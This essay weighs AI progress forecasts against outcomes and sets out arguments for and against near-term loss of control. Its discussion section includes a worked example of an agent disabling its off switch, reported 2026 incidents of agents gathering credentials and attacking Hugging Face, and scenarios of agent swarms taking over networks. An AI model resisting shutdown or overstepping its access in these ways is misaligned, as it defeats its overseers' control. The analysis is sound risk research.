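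These failures are good evidence that brilliant researchers can misjudge how far a promising method will go. They are less useful for estimating how likely today's forecasts are to be wrong, because people retell the most spectacular failures and forget the duller forecasts. Simon also had few measurements to extrapolate from, whereas today's forecasters have years of test scores.

Prominent people still predict too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which had been settled by September. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong ones were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce, each by 2025 or earlier. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its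 one-in-five success rate can't be generalized to all AI forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too late

Over the past two years, forecasts of measured AI capabilities have more often been too low than too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, people would have done pretty well by assuming that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

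On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought that forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November update estimated the best models' time horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. By that estimate, her January median was too low, though the result was near the top of her range, and her March guess looks too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

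In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Models had nearly reached that level by 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025, although newer data already pointed to faster growth.

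The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That takes 2.4 doublings from the 1.5-hour starting point, or one every one and a half to two years. Either they expected the trend to slow dramatically, or they didn't work out what it implied.

Cotra and Tom Davidson made a similar mistake about algorithmic progress in their older forecasts. They were close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve 30% a year, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The retrospective puts the true rate at 200%, which means tripling each year. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the higher one.

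Experts have also disagreed widely about specific achievements. When the Institute asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came about 14 years before 2040. Whether AI solved the problem is debatable because Alpöge had a part in the proof, but 30% now looks much too low.

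### AI 2027 against its own schedule

*AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, month by month. When it came out in April 2025, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. An important reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The team reversed that judgement 11 months later in response to METR's report.

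The team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event two years into the story would happen after about three. Second Thoughts points out that this average mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it, but uplift was at only 17%.

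Uplift, the speedup from AI, matters most to the scenario because it drives the intelligence explosion. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Agents did improve a great deal during 2026, but a change from 17% of the prediction to five months ahead also suggests that nobody can yet measure uplift well. Anyone comparing real progress with *AI 2027* should check which of its predictions a claim of "ahead" or "behind" refers to.

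### From benchmarks to effects on society

A good record of predicting benchmark scores is some evidence that a forecaster understands how models improve. The evidence is weaker than the number of correct predictions suggests, because scores on most tests rise together. Someone who correctly predicted fast progress on ten tests may have been right only that models would improve quickly overall.

It is even weaker evidence about effects on society, which also depend on customers, managers, courts and voters. Astral Codex Ten found that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Yet one member of the *AI 2027* team has since acknowledged that AI propaganda, which the earlier scenario had featured, hasn't been as effective as feared. The Ledger's small sample is similar, in that a forecast about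 a mathematics contest came true while forecasts about radiologists and the workforce failed. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on what people pay for and it exceeded the *AI 2027* prediction.

The Institute's panel has barely changed its view of AI's social effects. Its members rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The experts may again be revising their forecasts too slowly, or they may think that faster progress on tests has little effect on how quickly institutions adapt.

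A forecast of displacement therefore needs a separate estimate for each step. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028, and a 20% chance that, if it does, employers will have handed over most of that work by 2031. The chance of both is 10%. Forecasters can base the first estimate on a long series of measurements, but nobody has a comparable record for the second.

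## Arguments for and against treating loss of control as a near-term concern

An AI system that can work alone for months would cause a loss of control only if it acted against people's wishes and they couldn't stop it, or if they handed control to it. Trends in test scores don't show whether either will happen. People who worry about losing control in the next few years rely on arguments about goals, reaction times and institutions. Their critics point to slow adoption, the limits of current methods and market prices.

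### Why a harmless goal could lead an agent to resist control

The oldest of these arguments comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals over long periods without supervision.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach after someone switches the system off or retrains it.
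3. A capable system will recognise this and act on it.
4. People will not be able to prevent it.

The conclusion is that people could lose control even of a system whose goal is harmless.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a report. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the off switch raises that to 90%, which makes it the better plan even if the agent doesn't fear death or want power.

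Disabling the switch can become the worse option if the agent also assigns a penalty to interfering with its operators. If a finished report is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.2, disabling the switch is worth 0.7, less than the 0.72 from leaving it alone. Developers try to train such a penalty into their models. But if the report is worth 100, disabling the switch gains the agent 18 before the penalty, so subtracting 0.2 hardly matters. A safe agent would have to rule out interference regardless of the gain.

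The main dispute is whether real systems judge everything by one goal. Amodei has objected that the argument tacitly assumes an obsessive focus on a single narrow goal. In a LessWrong discussion, *on the adolescence of technology*, a critic replies that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption, and that a system with complicated preferences can still behave as if it had one narrow goal.

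The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Agents gathered access and credentials, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted, but nearly always to complete a task or improve its score, and some sacrificed their own runs. This behaviour is weaker and less consistent than the argument describes. Training on longer tasks could make it more consistent, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets the task finished. The claim that people couldn't prevent it has less support so far, since OpenAI and AISI shut their agents down once they understood what was happening. The argument is a good reason to expect the tendency, but it doesn't show when an agent could succeed.

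### Whether a warning would come in time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared later the same month, written by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 19 others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026) says in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

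The case for treating loss of control as a near-term concern depends on whether people would have enough warning to prepare. If AI speeds up its own development, they would have less warning, but passing a law or building a vaccine factory would still take years. Waiting for a clear sign of danger could then mean acting too late.

Suppose a warning sign appears when a dangerous system is three years away at the ordinary pace of progress, and safeguards take two years to prepare.

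| Pace of progress | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 months | Safeguards ready 12 months early |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 6 months late |
| Five times as fast | 7 months | 17 months late |
| Ten times as fast | 4 months | 20 months late |

On these invented figures, waiting fails if the pace doubles, and METR judged that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. They assume that research keeps producing progress at the rate some historical estimates suggest and that nothing else slows it down.

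Defences lag behind attacks more in some fields than in others. In hacking, AI might speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

Amodei also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, though testers could measure much of the necessary skill on isolated networks. Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is striking partly because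 he had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe.

The weakest premise is that progress would speed up abruptly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of a feedback loop, while others see something more mundane, like moving from paper to spreadsheets. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time needed to produce each new generation of AI to fall rapidly towards zero.

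Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many would fit into two years. But if training and testing can't take less than three months, only four generations fit into two years. After that, capability doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year, but never becomes infinite. That would still be much faster than any legislature acts, so Ord's result weakens the most extreme scenarios more than the argument about warning time.

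Chan and colleagues acknowledge other reasons there might be more time. AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Even a superhuman system might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and permits. AI could also speed up safety research, though whether this helps depends on whether safety or capabilities research benefits more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety research and deliberation inside the company.

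### Losing control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can supply the labour, they depend on people less. It is hard for any one firm or country to hold back from automating, because rivals that automate would outperform it. People could then lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

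Chan and colleagues raise the related danger that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. A general who orders an attack on a parliament needs soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse, but machines built to obey him would not.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people's influence depends on their economic usefulness. Pensioners in most democracies do little paid work but have a good deal of political power, because they vote and the courts protect their property. Supporters of the argument reply that working people run the elections and the courts, and that this protection might not survive once machines did that work too. Countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments rely less on taxpayers, offer an imperfect test. Many are less accountable as a result, but Norway, which had strong institutions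 before it found oil, remained a democracy.

A society-wide loss of this kind would need AI to replace far more labour than it had by the summer of 2026, so it is unlikely to be complete by 2031. Partial versions are much closer. At the software firm that ordered a doubling of output, for example, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of code changes. Chan and colleagues expect something similar in AI research. As people do less of the work, they lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them, and a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successor. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control, through many separate decisions to skip a check that seemed to take more time than it was worth.

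### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case against treating loss of control as imminent. Their newsletter of the same name describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Their argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. A system may be able to run a hospital, but it has no power over the hospital until people connect it to the records, give it permission to act and accept its decisions. Safety worries, regulation and habit slow these steps, which gives people time to correct mistakes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, summarises their view that people and organisations will keep control and that controlling AI will become a growing part of many jobs.

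They also expect slow adoption to slow AI progress. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they think many skills can be learned only from feedback in real use, so each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Five rounds would take 15 years if each required three years of experience in offices and hospitals, but only 15 months if automatic tests could supply the feedback in three months. The shorter period is clearly closer to the truth for mathematics and programming. Second Thoughts also says that a superhuman programmer might develop general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields with less feedback. The poor results on judgement tasks suggest that this carry-over has been limited so far, though those results are improving.

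Slow adoption protects people less from agents inside AI companies. No customer had adopted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It needed only its tools and the internet access it had through a mistake. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that these were ordinary failures with ordinary remedies, such as limiting permissions and turning on monitoring. That is a good argument that people can prevent such failures, but it doesn't show that companies in a race will do so every time.

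The historian Adam Tooze (2026) observes in *Against historic normalization* that people facing uncertainty tend to choose analogies with reassuring endings. His examples are the Cold War and other political episodes, but the caution also applies to comparisons with electricity or the computer, which make the slow timetable sound natural. Past technologies provide good evidence about how slowly hospitals change, but little evidence about a technology that might do research on its own successor.

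AI agents could escape human control even if AI is slow to replace workers. Although oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's overall view, she thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Employers have to choose to replace their staff, and most are slow to do so, but an agent needs only one gap in its restrictions to escape from a test.

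### Whether current methods can produce general intelligence

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world, and that errors accumulate as it writes. If each fragment of text has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 has almost none.

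The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends mostly on errors being irretrievable. If a model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective rate drops to one in 100,000, and the chance of completing 10,000 fragments without an unrepaired error rises to 90%. Models now check their own work, run programs and submit proofs to Lean. The long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if errors accumulated at anything like the uncorrected rate. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because the evidence of rapid progress comes almost entirely from work on computers.

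Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Astra's score on unfamiliar games looks like a strong counterexample. Marcus could fairly reply that the code Astra wrote to solve a maze, and the Lean checks behind the proofs, are the symbolic tools he said were missing. If so, he may be right about neural networks alone, but that would give little reassurance about agents, which have those tools.

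Another proposed gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thinks no amount of current training can really duplicate it, but adds that the gap matters less because companies train a new frontier model every couple of months. The agents at OpenAI also partly compensated for the gap by leaving notes for one another.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right that general intelligence needs new ideas, loss of control could still be a near-term concern. A system could be very good at hacking and persuasion and still be unable to load a dishwasher. AI could also help researchers find the missing ideas sooner, though the models are weakest at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

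### What market prices can reveal

The political commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who think AI is a normal technology trust market indicators, while those who expect limitless wealth or destruction trust people in the industry. When a critic pointed him to METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, he replied that such charts may mislead, citing Naam's comparison with real work.

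The market argument has some force because investors lose money when they are wrong. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + yearly risk of catastrophe + expected growth in consumption.

People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so either expectation would raise interest rates. With impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. It would be 11% if investors expected AI to raise growth to 10%, and 8% if they expected ordinary growth with a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe. Ordinary long-term rates would therefore suggest that most investors expect neither. A commenter in a forum discussion, *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, claims that only a small minority of professional investors believe in near-term general AI.

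Share prices are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post's *The AI rally may have finally met its match in the Fed* (2026) reported in June that the expected stock-market listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would value the companies at just under $4 trillion in total, far more than their revenue at the time could easily justify. The newspaper took this as a sign of a bubble, though it can also be seen as a bet that AI will be transformative. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. That same month, chip shares fell 10% in a day because strong employment figures made investors fear higher interest rates.

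Share prices are also not independent of the charts Hanania distrusts. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart closely for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up. If investors price shares partly from the chart, those prices can't be used to check it.

Share prices are an especially poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 70% chance of an ordinary future in which an AI company's shares are worth $100, a 20% chance of a boom in which they are worth $300, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which they are worth nothing. Their expected value is $130, which is higher than the $100 they would be worth if neither extreme were possible, despite the risk of catastrophe. An investor who foresaw the catastrophe couldn't profit much from betting on it, since there might be no one left to pay.

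The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* answers sceptics like Hanania by pointing out that people have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. That record is a good reason to take the trend lines seriously, but it is not evidence of how agents will behave or how well people will supervise them.

### The calls to slow down

Amodei wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't ask them to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He believes that with today's models, researchers could make good use of even an extra year or two.

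His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

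Simple arithmetic shows why he wants others to join. If a company is six months ahead and halves its pace, a rival at full speed catches up after 12 months. By then, the leader has made six months of progress instead of 12, so it has gained only six months for safety work and lost its lead. To gain a year or two, it would need its rivals to slow down as well.

Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

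Six METR evaluators have employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. Their independence is imperfect. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's report, who declined. METR's new rules would require anyone in that position to withdraw.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Zvi also thinks that a company racing to lead so it can set a good example pushes others to race. Critics on the other side suspect marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when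 the first essay appeared. Such a motive would be a reason to put more weight on evidence that Anthropic doesn't control, though it wouldn't settle whether the argument is sound.

### Deciding before the forecasts are settled

Preparing for loss of control can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic loss of control in the next five years, spread evenly over that period, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output. Suppose also that preparation takes three years, costs $100 billion and, once complete, prevents a quarter of such catastrophes. If preparation began now, it would be complete for the last two years, which carry a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. It would therefore reduce expected losses by $200 billion, twice what it cost.

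If work starts now, it finishes in time for the last two of the five years, or 40% of the cases. The expected benefit is

0.02 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $100 trillion = $200 billion,

which is twice the cost. Suppose instead that people wait two years for evidence that settles the question. Preparation would then finish at the end of the fifth year, too late to help. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

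| Assumptions | Net benefit of starting now | Net benefit of waiting two years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +$100 billion | 0 |
| Preparation takes one year | +$300 billion | +$199 billion |
| Preparation takes one year and costs $300 billion | +$100 billion | +$196 billion |
| The risk is 0.5% | −$50 billion | 0 |
| Preparation prevents only 10% of catastrophes | −$20 billion | 0 |

Waiting is better when preparation is quick and expensive, because people then pay for it only if the danger turns out to be real. Acting early is also a mistake if the measures don't fit later systems. Lawfare warns that definitions in current bills may not cover future models, and Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 for a similar reason.

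Slowing AI down costs much more than preparing. If a slowdown delayed every possible catastrophe by two years, preparation might finish in time for 80% of cases instead of 40%. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, that improvement is worth an extra $200 billion. But if each year of delay costs $1 trillion in lost benefits, including medical ones, the slowdown costs $2 trillion. It breaks even at a risk of 20%, close to the 17% that Christiano's estimates imply for a single year at full speed. If the loss from a catastrophe is instead $1,000 trillion, because extinction would also deprive later generations of their lives, the slowdown is worth its cost even at a 2% risk. Much of the dispute about slowing down therefore comes from disagreement about the size of the risk and how much the distant future counts.

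A large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, so the calculation also has to include the harm that precautions might do. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the first row of the table, a measure that added a one in 1,000 chance of an equally bad outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship, would cancel the whole $100 billion.

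Measures that cost little and keep options open are the easiest to justify. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows how the next phase will go. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal, so both sides have reason to support such reporting, even though they expect it to show different things.
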